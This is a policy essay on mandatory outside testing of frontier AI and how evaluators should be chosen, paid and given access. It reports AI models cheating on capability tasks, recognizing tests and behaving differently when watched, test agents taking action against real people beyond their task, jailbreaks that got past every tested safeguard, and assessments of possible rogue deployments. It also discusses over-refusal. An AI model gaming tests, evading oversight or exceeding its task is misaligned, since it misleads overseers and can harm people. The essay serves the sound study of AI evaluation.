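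Anthropic expects its four areas to change but does not specify who would change them. Leaving changes to Congress would protect companies from sudden new demands, but each change might take years. An agency could act faster, but the danger of political misuse would be greater. Congress could reduce that danger by writing the criteria for adding a risk into the statute, such as severe harm that is difficult to reverse, and by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and invite objections first. In an emergency, the agency could add a risk immediately, but the addition would lapse after a year unless Congress confirmed it. The agency should also be able to remove a risk through the same procedure, for instance if better defenses had made a once-dangerous ability harmless.

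## What can an outside test establish about a model?

Mandatory testing is worth no more than the tests themselves. A law could ask an outside tester to answer any of four questions, and each needs different evidence:

- What can the model do? Testers set it a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and try to get its best performance.
- What does the model tend to do? Testers watch what it does when it has a chance to misbehave.
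- Do the safeguards hold? Testers try to get dangerous help from the finished product despite its filters.
- Is the company's overall judgment of risk sound? Testers compare the company's conclusion with its records, what its staff tell them and their own results.

A model may be able to carry out an attack but never attempt one on its own. It may also behave well with ordinary users but become dangerous once someone gets past its filters. A statute that only requires "testing" doesn't specify whether the tester must assess what the model can do, what it does on its own, or how hard its filters are to bypass.

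### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that breaks into a test network can break into similar networks, but if it fails, the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that differences in elicitation changed the results on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

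Compute is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ranks hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them and estimates the longest task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours when testers allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when they allowed 50 million. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a smaller budget would have reported that every model failed.

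Extra compute raises scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with unusually large compute budgets. Compared with the usual budget, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, but by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice.

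Part of the gain came from letting models try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by about 15 points when the testers told models whether each answer was right, and by about 8 when they did not. A hacker gets that feedback within minutes of trying an attack, while someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks to learn whether a step has worked. A larger budget may therefore reveal less about biological risk than about hacking.

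A tester should therefore report how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has leveled off, a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, though better tools might still change the result.

Even a success needs checking, because the model may have cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. R&D World reports that METR could test the model before release and read its raw reasoning, so poor access was not the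 cause. AISI also looks for cheating in its hacking tests, but treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts.

### Example: 300 requests without a failure

*Northmere, the imaginary developer, has improved the filter that should block requests for help with a biological weapon. Outside testers send it 300 such requests, chosen independently and at random from a large collection. The filter stops all 300.*

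The filter may still have a weakness that these 300 requests happened to miss. If it lets through a share p of all such requests, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest plausible value of p, testers usually ask which value would make a clean run only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

They can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the filter misses no more than about 1 percent of these requests. That allows up to 10,000 failures in a million similar attempts. Northmere would just meet a standard that required the filter to block 99 percent of such requests. If one request had got through, the upper limit would have been about 1.6 percent, and the company would have failed to meet the standard.

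If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that a filter fails less than once in a million requests would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. If the testers had written 30 requests and reworded each ten times, the results might provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the limit would be close to 10 percent.

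But a determined attacker chooses the requests most likely to work instead of trying them at random, learns from each refusal and may need to succeed only once. Even an attacker who learned nothing would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one of 300 requests past a filter that misses 1 percent. An attacker who finds a reliable method can use it every time and share it with others.

### Measuring safeguards by the effort needed to break them

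Testers can address this problem by attacking the model themselves and recording how long it takes to succeed. AISI's specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting around a model's safety rules. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

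This measure is more useful than a pass rate because a regulator can compare it with the effort a real attacker might make. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break would stop a casual user but not a foreign intelligence service. But the measure shows only how much effort one team needed, and a better or luckier team might have been faster.

A safeguard test can also measure the wrong thing. Developers and academics often report how frequently a model refuses requests, assuming that more refusals mean more safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models prompts about biological research and scored how well their refusals separated dangerous requests from legitimate ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but was better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused most often and barely distinguished between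 them. If a law had set a minimum refusal rate, Kimi would have met it most easily, while turning away many scientists with ordinary questions.

### Models that recognize tests

A test of how a model tends to behave is useful only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so they could behave differently in each.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

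These results show what models can recognize when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The score could also understate a model's ability, since the model might hide it by answering dishonestly.

Studies have reached different results on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note saying that the prompt was a test. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several other experiments. In one, researchers edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, which had at most a small effect on their answers. In another, similar edits changed how often models took covert actions. In a third,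 the effects varied between models in both size and direction.

The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the behavior, so testers can't apply a standard correction. Recognizing a test could even make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has detected that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

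A mandatory testing law would need a rule for inconclusive results. If the law required only that a test take place, a company could release its model after an inconclusive result. If it required a favorable result, an evaluator who honestly reported uncertainty could delay the release of a harmless model.

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize, but they can do more damage. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and some went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It reported the incident in August and resumed most testing by October 1. If the law had made releases depend on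 those evaluations, companies would have had to wait for the institute, find another tester or release their models without the results.

Watching models after release will not easily make up for weak tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report from December, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### How well do tests predict behavior in use?

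OpenAI has published one of the few large comparisons between predictions made from tests and what models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They cut off each conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. They used these rates as predictions and compared them with the rates in real conversations after release.

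When the rate of a kind of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so only 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. This comparison covers only prohibited content, which both methods measured. The difficult prompts can still be useful for finding a model's worst behavior, which is their purpose. But a regulator that used them to judge whether a new model was safer than the last one would often have been wrong.

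The simulation was less accurate about exact rates. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. This happened 35 times in 100,000 conversations, about 21 times as often as predicted. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The researchers blame most of the largest errors on differences between their test setup and the real product, which they say they can reduce.

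The method did make tests harder to recognize. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9 percent of the traditional ones and 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. The traditional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

An outside tester could not easily repeat this work, because it depends on recent private conversations that only the developer has. Outsiders could still learn something from public data, but much less than the company could. Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 64 percent of cases, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Its estimates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 when it used OpenAI's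 own data.

Testers also learn little about catastrophic failures from sampling ordinary conversations. If a model fails disastrously once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a one in ten chance of including such a failure. The state laws mainly address failures of this kind, so testers still need to run targeted attacks on the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a wider "evaluation gap" between pre-release test results and real-world performance. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that had done well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

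### What each level of access reveals

What testers can establish also depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Access | What testers can establish | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Whether they can get dangerous help from it, and with how much effort | How capable the model is behind its filters |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | Much more of what the model can do | Whether the safeguards hold, and how the company uses the model |
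| Staff and documents, along with the model | Whether the evidence supports the company's judgment of risk | Whether the company has hidden something important |

Testers need to examine the model both with and without its safeguards. If they test only the finished product, they may miss a dangerous ability because the model refuses to show it, and a future jailbreak, a stolen copy or a change in the filters could expose that ability. They may overstate the danger to the public if they test only the version without safeguards.

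Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call access "black-box" when testers can only submit questions and read the output. With "white-box" access, testers can also examine the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it. This may help when a model recognizes that it is being tested and changes its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal calculations, which black-box access would not have allowed, and made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

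Time matters as much as access. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, far short of the EU Code's 20 business days. With more time, testers can fix faulty experiments, repeat surprising ones and write new ones for the specific model. More time also protects developers, because a hurried tester may report a danger that isn't there.

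The EU Code promises testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that queries may be enough for a minor update, while full access may suit a model whose release depends on the result. By that reasoning, a law that let officials block a model should give testers the deepest access. But deeper access increases the risk that someone leaks trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and it takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms.

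Testing a model alone cannot show whether the company's judgment is sound. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of a broader assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which the agents would keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures.

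This conclusion depends on the companies' security and monitoring as well as on what the agents can do, so METR could not have reached it by querying public models. The evidence was still incomplete, because the companies could redact confidential information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged that they mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also argue for assessing the whole company. Many of the contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, but they are frank about its limits. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They also warn that parts of an audit may become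 misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. An audit should therefore state the conditions under which its findings remain valid.

### Is the science too young for a pass mark?

Opponents of mandatory testing can use much of this evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls research into suitable measures of AI capabilities and their effects "immature and fragmented". Suppose a law had barred the release of any model that could complete 50-hour software tasks half the time. The law would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol if METR counted cheating as failure, and barred it under either of the other two scoring rules. A limit on hacking ability would have the same problem, because the estimate rose sevenfold when AISI increased the token budget. In both cases, a technical choice that few legislators would notice could decide whether a company may release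 its model.

Supporters of regulation reply that it would advance the science of testing. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, presents METR's pilot as a model for what Congress should require. Brundage and colleagues call for accredited auditors, more research and early trials of stronger audits. Without a legal requirement, evaluators depend on whatever access companies choose to give them and may never get the data they need to improve their methods.

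This reply is convincing where testers lack access, time or data. A law could give them weeks instead of days and let them use recent conversations under strict privacy rules. It could also require developers to predict how often a model will misbehave and publish the actual rate once it is released. Within a few years, regulators would know much more about which tests predict how models behave after release.

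The reply is weaker where no reliable testing method exists yet. A legal duty to test can't stop models from recognizing that they are being tested. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". METR and AISI have also made much of their progress without compulsory testing, though developers cooperated with them.

Legislators can attach consequences to some test results without setting a universal pass mark. If testers get dangerous help from a finished product, or a model carries out a serious attack without cheating, the evidence is already strong enough for a regulator to act on. A test that finds no danger is much weaker evidence, and the law should not treat it as proof of safety or let a company use it as a defense if the model later causes harm. Every test report should state how much compute, time and access the testers had. A minimum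 standard for safeguards could come first, based on how long skilled attackers need to break them. A pass mark for what a model tends to do should wait until testers can show that its behavior in tests predicts its behavior in use.

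## Who should do the testing, and who should pay for it?

Even a good test can lead to a misleading report if the tester needs to please the company. Most American proposals call the testers independent but let the company choose and usually pay them. Evidence from other industries suggests that someone else should choose the tester and that companies should pay into a common fund. In AI, money is only part of the problem, because the company also controls access to the model.

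### Four designs

| Design | Who appoints the tester | Who pays | What secures access | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The government | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Law | The agency, except for classified results |
| Licensed private evaluators | Usually the company, from a licensed list | Usually the company | Law | Depends on the statute |
| Industry body under government supervision | The body's board | Mostly the developers | The body's rules, if the government backs them | The body |
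| Evaluators inside the company | At present, the company | The company, donors or the evaluator itself | An agreement with the company | The evaluator, after the company's redactions |

Legislators can combine these designs. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give licensed private evaluators continuing access to the largest companies.

Government testers have the least financial reason to please a developer, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that private testers lack. But a president who wants a model released or held back may pressure the officials who test it. Government testing doesn't have to depend on taxpayers. New York's new AI office will charge its costs to large developers, and the US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from fees that companies pay. Companies that pay such fees still can't switch to a more lenient agency. A government can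 also delegate some of the work to the company's own employees, as it does in aviation.

Anthropic has changed its view of how much testing governments should do. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), it expected them to carry out a relatively small number of tests, mainly on national security. Its June 2026 framework says that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace private ones.

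Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe "regulatory markets" in which the government decides what result it wants and licenses private firms to check for it. Each developer must hire one of these firms, and the firms compete to find better and cheaper methods. The independent verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act follow this model. Competition could improve the tests much faster than a government rulebook would. But the developer is the customer, and it may prefer the most lenient firm. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". The government can revoke a lenient firm's license, but it first has to discover the leniency.

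### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body in July 2026, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that supervises American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join FINRA. It gets most of its money from members' fees and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

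In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes an AI body that would write tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would provide most of the money, so that the body could pay for scarce experts and large amounts of compute. It would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, and it would update its tests about every three months at first. In time, it would write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

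At first, developers would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis does not specify who would choose the board, whether it would publish test results, or what would happen to models that a company uses only internally.

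The leading developers broadly support outside scrutiny. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted it before models are released, along with a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that their companies were discussing a joint standards body by September.

FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so no single member can cut off much of its funding. An AI body might have six large members, and one could put much of the budget at risk by threatening to leave. Membership would therefore have to be compulsory and the fees fixed by law. Even under government supervision, such a body can miss wrongdoing. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that its staff had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud despite repeated warnings. In its 2024 paper, Anthropic also warned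 that industry consortia may favor rules that only big companies can afford.

Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk has suggested rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the right skills and a strong motive to find faults. They also have a motive to exaggerate those faults and learn trade secrets, or to go easy on a competitor that will test them next.

### When the company chooses and pays

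An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be, because it wants the company to hire it again and other potential clients are watching. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many AI assessors are small, which makes them especially vulnerable. There are only a few frontier developers to work for, so an evaluator that offends one may lose a large part of its market.

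Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, had the same conflict. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage-backed securities could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of these securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress. The conflict was only one cause. The agencies also used models that badly underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices, and a different way of paying would not have fixed those models.

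In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board, instead of the banks, choose which agencies rated such securities. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into effect. By then, banks and agencies had spent decades building their businesses around letting banks choose. AI evaluation is still a young business, so changing who chooses the evaluator should be easier now than after a few firms dominate the market.

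### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from a field experiment in western India. The state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years, beginning in 2009. About half the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

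1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random 20 percent or so of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The old auditing system was badly corrupted. Its auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

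Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors. The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts.

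The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. It also depended on a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity. Honest reporting would probably have changed much less if the factories had not risked such penalties.

The first two changes would be easy to copy in AI. An agency could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk, choose one at random, and pay it from a fund that every large developer pays into. Anthropic's framework suggests a common fund, and random assignment in high-stakes cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and fund them. But random assignment only works if more than one organization is qualified to test for a given risk.

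Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI testing than to pollution testing. Two engineers who take readings from the same chimney should get about the same number, but two AI evaluators acting in good faith may get different results because they chose different prompts, tools and token budgets. A second team could still rerun a sample of the first team's tests with the same settings and read the transcripts for cheating that the first team missed. It could not check an overall judgment such as "the risk is low" this way, because there is no true reading to compare it with.

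### Example: when does leniency pay?

*Northmere, the imaginary developer, pays an evaluator $4 million a year, and the evaluator expects to keep the contract for five years. A critical report would raise the chance that Northmere replaces it by 30 percentage points. The evaluator's license, which it needs for all its clients, is worth $40 million to it. The government repeats 20 percent of evaluations and revokes the license of any firm it catches in a false report.*

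A critical report costs the evaluator, on average:

0.30 × 5 × $4 million = $6 million

If the repeat check always detects a false report, lying costs:

0.20 × $40 million = $8 million

Even an evaluator that cares only about money then does better by reporting honestly. If the check detects only half of false reports, lying costs the evaluator $4 million on average, less than the $6 million cost of honesty. The government would have to repeat more than 30 percent of evaluations to make honesty the better choice again. If an agency assigned the evaluator and paid it from a common fund, Northmere could not end the contract, and the evaluator would no longer lose $6 million by being honest.

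### METR staff inside Anthropic

The fourth design is already in use. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator needs expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company it evaluates. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

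Evaluators embedded in an AI company can learn much more than outside testers who only get access to a model for a limited time. They can observe a model during training, talk to the engineers and check whether the company follows its own rules.

METR published its first large assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. The assessment shows both the value and the limits of this access. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

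That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help competitors do the same. But readers still have to trust METR on much of the argument. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. That right is a useful minimum, but a law could go further and require that the government receive the unredacted report, as the FRONTIER Act would. Anthropic's own framework might not have changed the outcome, because it also forbids evaluators to disclose confidential intellectual property.

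Critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

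METR's published work does not look like that of a captured evaluator. METR (2026) found in May that one of Anthropic's risk reports had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated R&D, and expected the company to revise it. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

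These disagreements are good evidence that METR was candid on matters where it had little to lose. None of them stopped a release. Gyges is right about authority, because METR works inside Anthropic by agreement and no law protects its place there.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Even so, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a Columbia University professor, found that its supervisors often deferred to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce the risk of their becoming too close to a company, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

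### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced similar agreements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI models), Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

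Using four organizations makes it harder for one evaluator friendly to the company to decide the outcome. It could also leave gaps between their agreed scopes, so that nobody tests for some risks. Delaying a report may do more harm than redacting it, because a report on a model loses much of its value once the company has replaced the model.

Goodfire has a different conflict of interest, because Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested in it as part of a $50 million funding round in 2025. A small stake does not necessarily affect Goodfire's judgment, but readers of its reports on OpenAI should know about it.

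### What would make an evaluator independent?

More than 100 researchers and evaluators tried to answer this in an open letter on September 18. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five:

1. No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes payment depend on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
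2. Companies embed several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies cannot retaliate against an unflattering report, and the evaluator's funding continues after one.
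5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Many of the signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from such rules, which include guaranteed funding. But the conditions are specific enough that outsiders can check whether they are met, and current practice does not meet some of them.

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would also provide embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's experience of deploying AI for businesses as an advantage. That work also gives Accenture a conflict of interest, because it earns money by helping clients adopt the product it will evaluate. In December 2025, it agreed with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. This looks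 like the "other significant commercial business" that the first condition rules out.

The forum has also written a more detailed standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company, consulted for it, or have a job offer from it. The evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard requires disclosure if a competitor owns the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it.

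Better drafting could close most of these gaps. A law could require evaluators to disclose their donors' investments and bar their staff from joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it. Anthropic's framework suggests such a cooling-off period. It would limit evaluators' job options, since AI companies are the main alternative employers, and some good people would refuse to become evaluators.

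Bak-Coleman's point about future access is more serious, because evaluators cannot solve it by setting rules for themselves. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, apart from free use of the company's models, but it still needs Anthropic's consent for the next one. Redwood Research, which also helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, is less vulnerable to losing access. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat". It could be one for an organization that depends on deep access, unless the law guarantees that access.

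Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessment has had limits in fields from finance to aviation, and that it needs a "clear allocation of responsibilities". If a verifier, an auditor and an agency each assume that another has checked the filter on a dangerous model, it may go unchecked.

### Are there enough evaluators?

The largest evaluators have very different resources. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute's American counterpart, now called CAISI. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic and its business partner Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, or an average of at least $200 million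 a year. If these plans hold, the two companies will soon spend more on evaluating AI than either government institute did.

METR's November assessment gives an idea of how many people a compulsory system would need. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and covered one of the four risks in Anthropic's framework. If each risk took as much work and every company needed two reviews a year, the total for one company would be:

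2.5 × 11 × 4 × 2 = 220 person-weeks

That is nearly five people working full time. The six companies that promised in the White House accord to hire an external auditor by December 31 would need about 29 people in total, and the twelve with published safety frameworks in 2025 would need about 57, both of which are achievable.

But METR mainly interviewed staff and analyzed internal data. Testing the models themselves would take many more people. At the EU Code's suggested minimum pace, one team testing each model for four risks could cover about three models a year. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, enough to keep ten teams busy for a year. GovAI forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower European threshold by the end of 2028, which would take 32 to 94 teams if each model needed one full test. Minor updates would need less testing, and the most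 dangerous models much more.

The existing evaluators could therefore probably cover the half-dozen largest developers if they divided the work and the law gave them access, but they could not test every model above the European threshold. Skilled staff are as scarce as money. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the main problems of the private market, which mostly deals with much simpler systems than frontier models.

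Lawmakers could save the specialists' time by having ordinary audit firms check whether a company follows its written procedures, which takes less knowledge of AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord's promise of independent assessment as a loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but accreditation would at least stop a company from calling any consultant an auditor.

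Anthropic suggested another saving in its 2024 paper. Companies would first run quick automated tests that cover many dangers and flag a model when in doubt, and experts would examine only the flagged models. This would work best for abilities that are easy to measure, such as finding software flaws. It would work poorly for detecting deception, because a model that recognized the automated test might behave well and never reach the experts.

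## Does the comparison with aviation hold?

Amodei wants AI regulation modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft may fly in the United States. The comparison works well for incident reporting, grounding and accident investigation, but badly for the approval itself, because the FAA checks aircraft against detailed standards and nobody has yet written equivalent ones for AI. Aviation also shows the risk of letting companies test their own products. The FAA relied on Boeing for some of the safety checks when it approved the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed.

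### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

Nobody may lawfully operate a civil aircraft in the United States without an airworthiness certificate, a requirement that the National Academies trace to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the approval of a new design into seven phases:

1. The manufacturer describes the aircraft and its intended use, and applies for approval.
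2. The FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules that this design must meet. It can add special conditions for new technology.
3. The manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, through tests, analysis, inspections or simulations. The FAA evaluates the plan.
4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality controls.
5. The manufacturer runs ground and flight tests. The FAA inspects the prototypes and oversees the flights.
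6. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
7. The FAA issues a production certificate, which allows mass production.

According to the FAA, a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years to certify, and a changed version of an existing type usually takes three to five.

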